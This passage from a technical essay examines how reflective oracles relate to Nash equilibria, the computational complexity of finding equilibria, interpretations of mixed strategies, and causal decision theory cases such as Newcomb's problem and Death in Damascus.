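| Mixed | ⅔ | ⅓ | ½ | ½ |

In the first two rows, the oracle answers 1 when the probability is above ½ and 0 when it is below. In the third, both probabilities are exactly ½, so the oracle may give any answers. If the oracle instead answered 1 about E_1 and 0 about E_2, player 1 would play a and player 2 would play b. E_1 would then return 1 with probability ¼ and E_2 with probability ¾, so both answers would be wrong. The theorem gives no reason to prefer any of the three equilibria.

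The converse still holds with three or more actions, because the oracle's odds in tied comparisons can give each agent its equilibrium mixture. Setting one agent's odds can't remove another agent's ties, since every agent plays its equilibrium strategy. But the "only if" half of Theorem 4.1 fails, for the same reason as in the single-agent case.

### When the world itself consults the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues allow F to make oracle calls, for instance when the simulated world contains other machines that use the oracle. Theorem 4.1 still holds, since it concerns the game that a given oracle defines. But the argument for the converse can fail, because correcting the oracle's other answers may change the payoffs.

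For example, let L be the liar machine that asks about (L, ½) and returns the opposite. A single agent chooses between action 0, which is always worth ¾, and action 1, which is worth whatever the oracle answers to (L, ½). If we start with an oracle that always answers 1 to this query, action 1 is worth 1, so taking it is the equilibrium of this one-player game. But every reflective oracle answers 1 to the query with probability ½, which makes action 1 worth only ½. The agent then takes action 0, so no reflective oracle produces the game we started with or its equilibrium.

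We can repair the argument if the starting oracle O is already correct about everything that affects the payoffs. We collect the n queries about the agents, every query that F might make, every query that the machines in those queries might make, and so on. If O is reflective on this collection, we keep its answers there and correct only the rest. The machines in the collection never make a call outside it, so these corrections can't change their behaviour.

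### Building a game from a set of queries

Equilibria can also be used to construct oracles. Taylor, posting as jessicata, traces the equivalence between oracle machines and Nash equilibria to an argument in an earlier forum comment. The paper's version is Theorem 5.1, which turns a list of queries R = {(M_1, p_1), …, (M_n, p_n)} into a game G_R whose Nash equilibria provide reflective answers to them. The list must meet three conditions:

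- it is finite;
- it is closed, which means that the machines on the list only ever ask the oracle about queries on the list;
- it is bounded, which means that there is a number B such that no machine on the list makes more than B oracle calls.

A natural construction has one player for each query. Player i's probability of choosing action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1 to (M_i, p_i). Action 0 always has payoff p_i, and the expected payoff of action 1 should be the probability that M_i returns 1. Player i then prefers action 1 when that probability is above p_i and action 0 when it is below, which are exactly the conditions for a reflective oracle.

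M_i's behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, so the payoff for action 1 has to depend on the players' actions. However, using those actions directly as the oracle's answers gives the wrong result. For example, if the action of the liar machine's player at threshold ½ served as the oracle's answer, action 1 would make the machine return 0 and give a payoff of 0, while action 0 would give a payoff of ½. The player would always choose action 0, whereas the correct oracle answers 1 half the time. Machines that repeat a question also cause trouble, because two calls to the oracle are independent, but using one player's action for both would give perfectly correlated answers.

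Fallenstein and colleagues solve both problems by adding players. For each of the n main players, they add B copy players, which must independently choose action 1 with the same probability as the main player. The copies' actions serve as the oracle's answers. Each copy has an auxiliary player that forces it to match the main player's probability. The game therefore has n(2B + 1) players, with two actions each.

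The payoff for a main player's action 1 comes from a polynomial. Let x_i be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the i-th query. M_i makes at most B calls, so we can list every possible sequence of answers and its probability. The probability that M_i returns 1 is then a sum of terms, each a fixed coefficient times a product of the x's. For a term such as 3x_1²x_2, the main player's payoff for action 1 includes 3 if two particular copies of player 1 and one particular copy of player 2 all choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. The copies choose independently, so if each copy chooses action 1 with the same probability as its main player, this term contributes 3x_1²x_2 to the expected payoff. Adding up the contributions from all the terms gives the probability that M_i returns 1.

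### How the auxiliary player forces a match

A copy gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches its auxiliary player's, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets 1 if its action matches the main player's but not the copy's, and 0 otherwise.

Let q be the probability that the main player chooses action 1, and p the probability that the copy does. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is p(1 − q) from action 0 and q(1 − p) from action 1. The first minus the second is p − q.

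If p is greater than q at an equilibrium, the auxiliary player strictly prefers action 0. The copy wants to match it, so the copy also always chooses action 0. Then p is 0, which can't be greater than q. If p is less than q, the auxiliary player always chooses action 1, so the copy does too, and p is 1, which can't be less than q. Therefore p = q. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the same lemma by considering separately the cases where the main player mixes, always chooses 0 and always chooses 1.

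The extra players don't distort the main player's incentives. Its action affects what its copies and their auxiliary players earn, but its own payoff for action 1 depends only on the copies' actions, which are held fixed when checking for a Nash equilibrium. Theorem 5.1 follows because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and at any equilibrium of G_R the main players' probabilities are reflective answers to the queries in R. Any reflective answers also give an equilibrium of G_R. If the main players use these answers as their probabilities, each copy uses its main player's probability, and each auxiliary player chooses at random with even odds, then no player can gain by changing strategy.

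This proves a special case of Theorem 2.1 without the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem. It also lets us find the answers by applying any algorithm for computing Nash equilibria to G_R.

### A machine that asks about itself twice

Let M be a machine that queries the oracle on (M, ¼) twice and returns 1 if both answers are 0, and 0 otherwise. Let R contain only the query (M, ¼). M makes no other queries and calls the oracle twice, so R is finite, closed and bounded, with n = 1 and B = 2. The game has 1 × (2 × 2 + 1) = 5 players: one main player, two copies and two auxiliary players.

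If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x². The main player gets ¼ for action 0. For action 1, it gets 1, minus 2 if the first copy chooses action 1, plus 1 if both copies do. A simpler rule for action 1 with the same expected value gives the player 1 if both copies choose action 0 and nothing otherwise.

At an equilibrium, both copies choose action 1 with the same probability x as the main player, so the main player compares (1 − x)² with ¼. If x were less than ½, (1 − x)² would be more than ¼ and the main player would always choose action 1, making x equal to 1. If x were more than ½, the main player would always choose action 0, making x equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x = ½. The copies therefore also choose each action with probability ½, which is optimal for them only if each auxiliary player does the same. The game has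 exactly one equilibrium, in which all five players choose each action with probability ½. A reflective oracle must answer 1 to (M, ¼) half the time, and M then returns 1 a quarter of the time.

If M's query uses the threshold ½ instead, the main player gets ½ for action 0 and the rest of the game stays the same. The auxiliary players still mix evenly, but the main player and the copies now choose action 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, the value found earlier for this machine. This probability is irrational even though every payoff in the game is rational, so an algorithm that outputs only rational numbers cannot return this equilibrium exactly.

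An approximation does not satisfy the definition either. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.29, M would return 1 with probability 0.71² = 0.5041. That is above ½, so a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty.

### Exact equilibria and irrational probabilities

Irrational equilibria matter for the method because Theorem 5.1 produces games with at least three players whenever any machine on the list calls the oracle. According to *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020), Nash pointed out that a three-player game may have only irrational equilibria, whereas a two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational one.

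In principle, standard methods for solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities can compute an exact equilibrium of any finite game. They specify each probability by giving a polynomial with integer coefficients and an interval that contains only one of its roots. The oracle's answers to a finite, closed, bounded set of queries are therefore computable, even when they are irrational. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) mentions four-player games with a single equilibrium whose probabilities cannot be expressed with roots of integers, and concludes that no finite algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium in general. This is true if the algorithm has to write the probabilities as fractions or roots.

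The complexity class FIXP covers the exact computation of fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, recounts that computing an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for this class. This means that the problem belongs to FIXP and that every other problem in FIXP can be translated into it efficiently. A fast method for computing exact three-player equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in FIXP.

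### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Two-player games avoid irrational numbers, but finding an equilibrium is still hard in general. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem is complete for another class, PPAD. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes the combinatorial reason that PPAD problems always have solutions. Each problem can be pictured as a very large network of arrows in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The network must consist of separate paths, loops and isolated points. If we know one end of a path, the path must have another end, which is a solution. Following the arrows always leads to it, but the path may be exponentially long.

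Most complexity theorists expect that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it. Finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete in the usual sense, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) informally calls the search "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be" given that fact. Finding a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard.

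The proof for two players uses an idea similar to that of Theorem 5.1. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), it constructs a game in which every equilibrium simulates a given circuit gate by gate, much as every equilibrium of G_R simulates a list of oracle machines. The first proof of this type needed four players, and later papers reduced the number to two.

These results don't automatically apply to the games in Theorem 5.1. The hard two-player games have many actions, while G_R has many players with two actions each. It might also be possible to find the oracle's answers quickly by some route that avoids games altogether. But Theorem 4.1 rules out an easy escape. Take any game with two actions per player and write the comparison machines E_i for it. If F makes no oracle calls, the queries (E_i, ½) form a finite, closed set, and each machine makes exactly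 2(n − 1) calls. Any method that finds reflective answers for such sets therefore finds a Nash equilibrium of the original game. (Using Theorem 5.1 for this would be a long detour, since it turns Battle of the Sexes into a game with ten players.)

So the question is how hard it is to solve games with many players and two actions each. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas and Hollender, 2022) gives tight hardness results for polymatrix games, in which each player plays separate two-player games against several others, uses the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The results concern well-supported approximate equilibria, where every action a player might take is within some margin ε of the best. For reflective agents, this approximation corresponds exactly to an oracle that has to be right about (E_i, ½) only when the probability that E_i returns 1 is more than ε/2 away from ½, so even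 an oracle allowed this much error can be hard to construct.

The number of players is also a problem. A list of 100 queries whose machines make up to 10 calls each leads to a game with 2,100 players, and its full payoff table would need an entry for each of 2^2100 combinations of actions. In practice, we would have to describe the game with a program that computes payoffs on request. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem about two-action games described this way, proved by Aviad Rubinstein (not Ariel Rubinstein, who wrote *Modeling Bounded Rationality*). For some fixed margin of error, any algorithm that learns about the game only by requesting payoffs needs exponentially many requests to find an approximate equilibrium, even if a small fraction of the players are allowed to exceed that margin.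 An algorithm that can read the machines' code might do better, but Rubinstein also proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for algorithms that can read the code.

Similar limits apply to small numbers of agents with many actions. Deng and colleagues prove a result that depends on PPAD-ETH, the assumption that the central problem in PPAD takes nearly exponential time. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then for every fixed margin below 1 there is a number of players at which no algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium within that margin in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a similar assumption about logical satisfiability, which recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude claim to refute. Deng and colleagues note that the speed-ups in those preprints are too small to contradict PPAD-ETH directly.

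Equilibria are much easier to find in some games with many players. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose each action, as when drivers choose between two roads. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Liu, 2026) reports that for any fixed number of actions and any fixed margin, known algorithms find an approximate equilibrium in these games in polynomial time. With two actions, the problem becomes PPAD-complete only if the margin shrinks very rapidly as the number of players grows. Liu also warns that an approximate equilibrium may be far from every exact one, so a small margin in payoffs doesn't guarantee that the oracle's probabilities are nearly right.

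For reflective oracles, this means that the method in Theorem 5.1 works well for small examples such as the five-player game, and for sets of queries with a convenient structure, but is unlikely to be fast in general. The agents' programs seem to need very little computation because each makes one oracle call, which counts as a single step, but that step includes all the computation needed to solve the game.

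### Beyond finite lists

A full reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many queries, so the corresponding game would need infinitely many players. Equilibrium algorithms for finite games don't apply to it, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that no reflective oracle is computable. At best, a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, and the paper proves that one particular reflective oracle is. It follows that no single program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether ordinary programs halt. Although a reflective oracle answers questions about programs' outputs, it can answer at random, so its answers don't contain enough information to decide the halting problem.

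Other reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, as Wyeth and colleagues point out. The argument for the converse of the Nash theorem shows why. Consider an infinite list of different machines, each of which queries the oracle about itself at the threshold ½ and returns the answer unchanged. Either answer is correct for each machine, so we can make the oracle's answers match any infinite sequence of zeros and ones. Each machine queries the oracle only about itself, so Theorem 2.1(ii) lets us make the oracle reflective on all other queries without changing these answers. If we choose a sequence that no program can approximate in the limit, then no program can approximate the oracle in the limit either.

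## Why the agents randomise, and what sets the odds

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every reflective oracle gives definite answers about the two comparison machines, so both agents always defect. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in fixed actions, so agents that use a reflective oracle must act randomly in that game, even though neither flips a coin to choose its action.

### Solving Matching Pennies

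Let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Let s_1 and s_2 be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads.

Player 1's expected utility is s_2 from heads and 1 − s_2 from tails, so

P(E_1 = 1) = (s_2 − (1 − s_2) + 1)/2 = s_2.

Player 2's expected utility is 1 − s_1 from heads and s_1 from tails, so

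P(E_2 = 1) = ((1 − s_1) − s_1 + 1)/2 = 1 − s_1.

Each agent plays whatever the oracle answers, so s_1 is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (E_1, ½), and s_2 is the probability that it answers 1 to (E_2, ½). We need values of s_1 and s_2 that make both answers correct.

- If s_2 is above ½, E_1 returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must answer 1 about it with certainty and s_1 is 1. But then E_2 never returns 1, so s_2 must be 0, a contradiction.
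- If s_2 is below ½, the oracle must answer 0 about E_1 and s_1 is 0. But then E_2 always returns 1, so s_2 must be 1, a contradiction.
- If s_2 is ½ and s_1 is above ½, E_2 returns 1 less than half the time, so s_2 must be 0, a contradiction.
- If s_2 is ½ and s_1 is below ½, E_2 returns 1 more than half the time, so s_2 must be 1, a contradiction.

Only s_1 = s_2 = ½ remains. Both machines then return 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer either query at random with even odds, and every reflective oracle does so.

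All the randomness in the agents' choices comes from the oracle's answers at an exact tie. Each agent makes one query and returns the reply, without flipping the comparison machine's coin.

A programmer could also write an agent that ignores the oracle and flips a fair coin. It would do just as well in this game, but the programmer would have to solve the game first to know what odds the coin should have.

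Each agent could use more queries to learn its opponent's odds, but this wouldn't help, because heads and tails both win half the time against an opponent who plays each with equal probability.

### Odds that depend on the other player's payoffs

The odds are even in Matching Pennies because the payoffs are symmetric. Suppose player 1 gets only ½ for matching on tails, and everything else stays the same.

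| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays tails** | 0, 1 | ½, 0 |

Player 1's expected utility is s_2 from heads and ½(1 − s_2) from tails, so E_1 returns 1 with probability ¼ + ¾s_2. This equals ½ when s_2 is ⅓. E_2 still returns 1 with probability 1 − s_1. We can rule out the other cases as before, with ⅓ as the dividing line for s_2, so the only solution is s_1 = ½ and s_2 = ⅓.

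We changed only player 1's payoffs, but player 1 still plays heads half the time, while player 2 now plays heads only a third of the time. More generally, if matching on tails gives player 1 a payoff of t, between 0 and 1, player 2 plays heads with probability t/(1 + t). If t is 0.1, this is 1/11.

Each player's odds have to give the other player's two actions the same expected payoff. Matching on heads is now worth twice as much to player 1 as matching on tails, so player 2 has to play tails twice as often as heads. Player 2's payoffs haven't changed, so player 1's odds don't change either. The copy players in the game G_R get their odds in the same way, from the payoffs of their auxiliary players.

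### The puzzle of the indifferent player

This is a strange way to set a rational player's odds. If player 1 plays heads half the time, player 2 gets ½ from heads, ½ from tails and ½ from any mixture of them, so player 2 has no reason to play heads a third of the time rather than half the time or never. If player 2 played heads with any probability other than a third, player 1 would strictly prefer one action and the equilibrium would break down, but player 2 gains nothing by keeping player 1 indifferent.

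Choosing at random also seems psychologically odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes Rubinstein's remark that "outside of Las Vegas we do not spin roulettes."

One traditional reason to randomise is to hide one's choice from an opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, already gave this reason. Randomising works well for this purpose in ordinary Matching Pennies, where a player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability wins half the time whatever the opponent does.

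In the uneven game, the same reasoning gives the wrong odds. Player 2's safest mixture is still even, since it wins half the time against any opponent. If player 2 played heads a third of the time, an opponent who always chose tails would cut player 2's average winnings to ⅓. Player 1's safest mixture is to play heads a third of the time, which yields ⅓ on average against any opponent. So a cautious pair would play s_1 = ⅓ and s_2 = ½, whereas the equilibrium is s_1 = ½ and s_2 = ⅓. Each player's expected payoff is the same in both cases, so neither has an obvious reason to prefer the equilibrium odds.

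Hiding one's choice makes even less sense as a reason to randomise when players want to coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that coordination games can have mixed equilibria too, even though their players have an incentive to reveal their choices.

### Small private differences in payoff

In 1973, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that players are almost never exactly indifferent. A payoff table leaves out small influences on each player, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as moods. Each player knows their own mood but not the other's, and picks the action that is strictly better given that mood. To everyone else, the player seems to choose at random. In his purification theorem, Harsanyi proved that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of such equilibria, in which nobody randomises, as the moods matter less and less.

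Suppose each player in the uneven game gets a private bonus for choosing heads, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. A negative bonus is a penalty. In equilibrium, player 2 chooses heads if their bonus is above about 0.0329, which happens with probability 0.3355. Player 1 chooses heads if their bonus is above about −0.0033, which happens with probability 0.5164.

We can check player 2's rule. It wins with probability 0.4836 with heads and 0.5164 with tails, so it should choose heads only when the bonus makes up the difference of about 0.033. For player 1, heads is worth 0.3355 before the bonus and tails about 0.3322, so heads is better unless there is a penalty of more than about 0.0033.

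If the bonuses lie between −ε and ε, player 2 plays heads with probability (1 + 2ε²)/(3 + 4ε²) and player 1 with probability ½ + ε/(6 + 8ε²). As ε shrinks, these approach ⅓ and ½, the probabilities in the original game. Player 2 now strictly prefers one option for almost every bonus, but player 1's incentives still determine how often player 2 chooses heads. If player 2 chose heads noticeably more than a third of the time, player 1 would choose heads with almost any bonus, and player 2 would then do better choosing tails with almost any bonus.

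The moods have to vary smoothly for this to work. If each bonus can only be 0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability, the uneven game still has no equilibrium without randomisation. Without randomising, player 2 could play heads only never, half the time or always, and none of these is close enough to ⅓. In equilibrium, player 2 is indifferent when their own bonus is 0.1, and player 1 when theirs is −0.1, so both still randomise in those moods. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues store their utilities in a lookup table, which has room for only finitely many moods, so adding moods to their payoffs wouldn't always remove the need for random answers.

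Harsanyi's account also assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium of the larger game. Player 2's cutoff of 0.0329 is right only if player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.5164, and player 2 has to expect this. The theorem explains why a player would choose heads about a third of the time without meaning to randomise, but not how the players come to predict each other correctly.

### Probabilities as the other players' beliefs

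In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) interpret the probabilities differently, without private payoffs or random choices. Each player chooses a definite action, and the mixture represents the other players' uncertainty about what it is. On this view, "player 2 plays heads with probability ⅓" means that player 1 assigns probability ⅓ to player 2 choosing heads.

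If both players are rational and each knows the other's payoffs, beliefs and rationality, player 1 must assign a probability of exactly ⅓ to player 2 playing heads. If player 1 assigned a higher probability, heads would be player 1's only best action. Player 2 would know this, expect heads with certainty and choose tails. Player 1 would know that too, and so could not have thought player 2 so likely to play heads. Lower probabilities fail for a similar reason. The argument has the same form as our solution of the game with an oracle, except that s_1 and s_2 are now beliefs about actions instead of the chances of those actions.

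No player has to randomise with the right odds, so we need not explain why an indifferent player would. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises, we can no longer predict from the equilibrium how the players will act. Every action that a player's opponent considers possible is a best response for that player, so any of the four combinations could occur. If a thousand separate pairs played the uneven game, every player 2 might choose tails, even though every player 1 believed that heads had a probability of ⅓.

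With a reflective oracle, ⅓ is the actual chance that player 2's program returns 1, so a thousand independent runs would return 1 about 333 times. This is closer to the older view of mixed strategies as real randomisation. Aumann and Brandenburger note that their analysis can also cover that view if it is applied to the mixtures players choose. A reflective oracle makes mixed strategies actually available to the players. According to the handbook chapter *Epistemic Game Theory*, when they are not available, assumptions about what players know generally cannot provide both necessary and sufficient conditions for equilibrium behaviour.

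A large population can also produce real frequencies without anyone randomising, if a third of the people who take player 2's role always choose heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the steady-state interpretation. It suits games that many people play many times, but it doesn't explain the odds in a single game between two particular programs.

### The oracle's answer to the puzzle

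With a reflective oracle, player 2 plays heads a third of the time because any other odds would make one of the oracle's answers false. Suppose that in the uneven game the oracle answered 1 about E_1 half the time, and 1 about E_2 with probability 0.4. E_2 would return 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle's answer about it would be acceptable. But E_1 would return 1 with probability ¼ + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.55, which requires the oracle to answer 1 about it with certainty. Since the oracle does so only half the time, its answer to player 1 would be false.

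Player 2 asks the oracle which of its actions is better. Since they tie, it can act on either reply and doesn't need a reason to prefer ⅓. The odds are determined by the oracle's need to answer the other agent correctly. The classical puzzle arises because we expect an indifferent player to choose the exact odds itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about beliefs in a coordination game between Ann and Bob. If Ann is indifferent, any mixture is a best response for her. But if Bob's belief about her mixture is correct, and his own equilibrium mixture is a best response to that belief, Ann must be playing her equilibrium mixture. A reflective oracle guarantees the correct information this argument needs. Fallenstein and colleagues compare the resulting constraint on the players' odds to self-ratification, a test in causal decision theory of whether an action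 still looks best once the agent takes into account its own choice of that action.

This explains why the odds are consistent, but it does so by making consistency part of the oracle's definition. An oracle that answered 1 about E_2 with probability 0.4 would not be reflective, and nothing in the model would move that probability towards ⅓. The agents don't learn the right odds, and they have no incentive to correct wrong ones. By Theorem 4.1, a reflective oracle for these two queries is equivalent to equilibrium play, so someone who doubts that real players would find the odds of ⅓ can equally doubt that they have anything like a reflective oracle.

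Still, the definition only requires the oracle to give correct answers about what machines return. It does not explicitly assume an equilibrium, or mention players, payoffs or best responses. The odds of ⅓ follow when we apply this general requirement to two machines that compare payoffs. The definition thus replaces an unexplained requirement on player 2 with a requirement that the oracle's answers be accurate, which is easier to understand but not necessarily easier to meet.

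Harsanyi's account and Aumann and Brandenburger's also rely on accurate information. Harsanyi's players need correct expectations about how often the other chooses each action, and Aumann and Brandenburger's players need to know each other's beliefs. Harsanyi best explains why player 2 would choose heads on a particular occasion, because his player 2 strictly prefers it, but he has to change the payoffs to get this result. The oracle produces the exact frequencies in the original game, but gives player 2 no reason to favour the action it takes.

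The oracle also avoids a difficulty that Aumann and Brandenburger face when there are more than two players. Players 1 and 3 might have different beliefs about player 2, so there may be no single probability for what they think. With an oracle, the probability belongs to player 2's program, so every agent that asks about it learns about the same number.

### Why the oracle's calls must be independent

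A Nash equilibrium depends both on each player having the right odds and on the assumption that separate oracle calls are independent.

Suppose instead that in ordinary Matching Pennies the oracle always gave both players the same answer, heads half the time and tails half the time. Each player would still choose heads with probability ½, so E_1 and E_2 would still return 1 exactly half the time. The oracle would meet both conditions for a reflective oracle on these queries. But the players' choices would always match, so player 2 would lose every round. Player 2 could win every round by choosing the opposite of the oracle's answer.

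The comparison machine, E_2, can't detect this problem because it compares heads and tails against player 1's overall odds and ignores what player 2's own answer implies about player 1's action. When the calls are independent, the answer gives no information about that action, so the comparison is correct.

The oracle's answers work much like the signals in Aumann's 1974 model, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each player in that model chooses an action based on a private signal that doesn't affect the payoffs. Rational players reach a mixed Nash equilibrium if the signals are independent, and a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given that player's own signal, if the signals may be correlated. Oracles with correlated answers would therefore need a stricter condition than the two in the definition, to account for what each answer reveals.

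With three players, independence also affects what an agent should expect from the other two. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which players 1 and 2 play Matching Pennies while player 3 chooses between west and east. For player 3, west pays 3 if the other two match and nothing if they differ, while east always pays 2. If players 1 and 2 choose independently with even odds, they match half the time, so west pays 1.5 on average and player 3 should choose east.

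But suppose player 3 still thinks that each of the others is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and also thinks that they will match three times out of four. West is now worth 2.25, so player 3's best action changes to west.

As player 3, an agent with a reflective oracle would choose east. Its comparison machine, E_3, runs the programs of players 1 and 2, which call the oracle independently. If we divide player 3's payoffs by 3 and let west be action 1, E_3 returns 1 with probability (½ − ⅔ + 1)/2 = 5/12, so the oracle must answer 0, which is east. If the oracle's answers to players 1 and 2 agreed three times out of four, E_3 would return 1 with probability (¾ − ⅔ + 1)/2 = 13/24, and the agent would choose west.

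Aumann and Brandenburger consider independence "dubious as an assumption" about players' beliefs, and in their main theorem for three or more players they derive it from other conditions. People often have good reason to think that two other players' choices are connected, for instance because the two grew up with the same customs. Independence is easier to accept for the oracle's calls, which are random events in an idealised model, but it is still an extra assumption. As the example of identical answers shows, it doesn't follow from requiring the oracle's answers to be correct.

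## What follows from the agents' causal reasoning

The agents play Nash equilibria because the question they ask the oracle comes from causal decision theory. The causal assumption enters only in the definition of the counterfactual world program W_i(a). The two conditions on a reflective oracle don't involve choice. If we change the definition of W_i(a), or replace the agents with ones that ask different questions, the same oracle can lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

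### What the counterfactual changes

In W_i(a), every other agent j still makes its own oracle call and returns 1 with probability s_j, whichever action we substitute for agent i's. This is true even if j is a copy of agent i or a machine built to predict i.

The agent's opinions about its world also stay fixed. If P(H) is the probability it assigns to a hypothesis H, then

U(a) = Σ P(H) × (the expected utility of taking action a if H is true),

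where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory, replaces P(H) with P(H | a), the probability of the hypothesis given that the agent takes action a. An action can then gain value by being good news about the world, even if it does nothing to bring the good news about.

According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the earliest versions of causal decision theory, by Robert Stalnaker and by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, assume that there is always a fact about which outcome each option would produce. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms assume only that there is a fact about each outcome's chance. W_i(a) fits the weaker assumption, because under each hypothesis it determines the chance of every outcome but not how a coin that nobody flipped would have landed.

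### The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the two programs had different numbers attached to them. If one program A takes both players' roles instead, the world program is W() = F(A(), A()). The causal counterfactual replaces one of the two outputs with an action a, which gives W_A(a) = F(a, A()). Defecting still yields ⅓ more than cooperating, however likely the copy is to cooperate, so the oracle must answer 0. Both copies then defect, and each gets ⅓.

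We could instead replace both outputs and define W_A(a) = F(a, a). Cooperating is then worth ⅔ and defecting ⅓, so the comparison machine returns 1 with probability (⅔ − ⅓ + 1)/2 = ⅔. The oracle must now answer 1, and both copies cooperate. Because they both cooperate, this version also passes the test that Fallenstein and colleagues set for counterfactuals, W() = W_A(A()). The oracle and the agent's one-line program are the same in both cases, so the defection comes entirely from the choice of counterfactual.

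The causal choice is more practical because the designer only has to identify the agent's own output. To replace both outputs, the designer must first decide which other parts of the world count as the same agent. This is easy for an exact copy but unclear for a program that is only similar. Making that decision also treats some parts of the world as special, which the theory was meant to avoid.

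### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise the closed box is empty.

Let action 1 be taking only the closed box and action 0 be taking both. The predictor uses the query (A, ½) to ask the oracle whether the agent takes one box with probability greater than ½, and fills the closed box if the answer is 1. Let f be the probability that the predictor fills the box.

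The counterfactual world program replaces the agent's action but leaves the predictor's query unchanged, so f is the same for both actions. The agent expects $1,000,000 × f from taking one box and $1,000 more from taking both. Dividing by $1,001,000 to scale the utilities, we get U(1) − U(0) = −1/1001. The comparison machine therefore returns 1 with probability 500/1001, which is just under 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent takes both boxes.

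The agent now takes one box with probability 0, so the oracle must also answer 0 to the predictor. The closed box is empty and the agent leaves with $1,000. This happens with every reflective oracle, and would still happen if the open box held only one cent.

A program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000. Against this predictor, a program that takes one box with probability 0.51 would do slightly better. The predictor would always fill the box, and 49% of the time the program would collect the extra $1,000, for an average of $1,000,490.

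### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced this case in 1978. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if Death is in the same city. Death has predicted which city he will choose. Whichever city he settles on, he has reason to think he should have picked the other.

Let action 1 be going to Aleppo. The agent gets utility 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies. Death is a program that queries the oracle on (A, ½), then goes to Aleppo if the answer is 1 and to Damascus if it is 0. Let s be the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo and d the probability that Death does. Then U(1) = 1 − d and U(0) = d, so the comparison machine returns 1 with probability 1 − d.

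If d is above ½, the agent must stay in Damascus. The oracle must then send Death to Damascus too, which makes d equal to 0. If d is below ½, the agent must go to Aleppo, and the oracle must send Death there, which makes d equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so d is ½. The oracle can answer Death at random only if the agent is equally likely to be in either city, so s is also ½. Death's oracle call is independent of the agent's, so the agent survives half the time.

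This problem has the same solution as Matching Pennies, although Death has no utility function and doesn't compare actions. Death only has to follow the oracle's answer about where the agent is more likely to be.

Suppose that travelling to Aleppo is a fifth as bad for the agent as dying. The agent is then indifferent between the cities when 1 − d − 0.2 = d, where d is the probability that Death goes to Aleppo, so d = 0.4. The agent still has to choose each city with equal probability, because otherwise Death would always go to the more likely one. It therefore makes the journey half the time and still survives only half the time, but an agent that always stayed in Damascus would always meet Death there.

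### The case for defecting and taking both boxes

Causal theorists defend these choices with an argument from dominance. In the standard version, which Joyce (2016) describes in *Causal decision theory*, two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to betray the other. Your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and you spend less time in jail if you betray them, whatever they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a player's cooperation is good evidence that a psychological twin will cooperate too, yet describes it as "auspicious but not efficacious".

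The argument describes the oracle programs accurately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copy makes its own independent call to the oracle, so replacing the first agent's output does not change the copy's action. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has acted before the agent chooses, and both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the closed box alone.

The usual objection is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists can reply that this compares agents facing different boxes. If we put the causal agent in front of the full box that the predictor prepared for a one-boxing program, it would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, while the one-boxing program would leave with $1,000,000.

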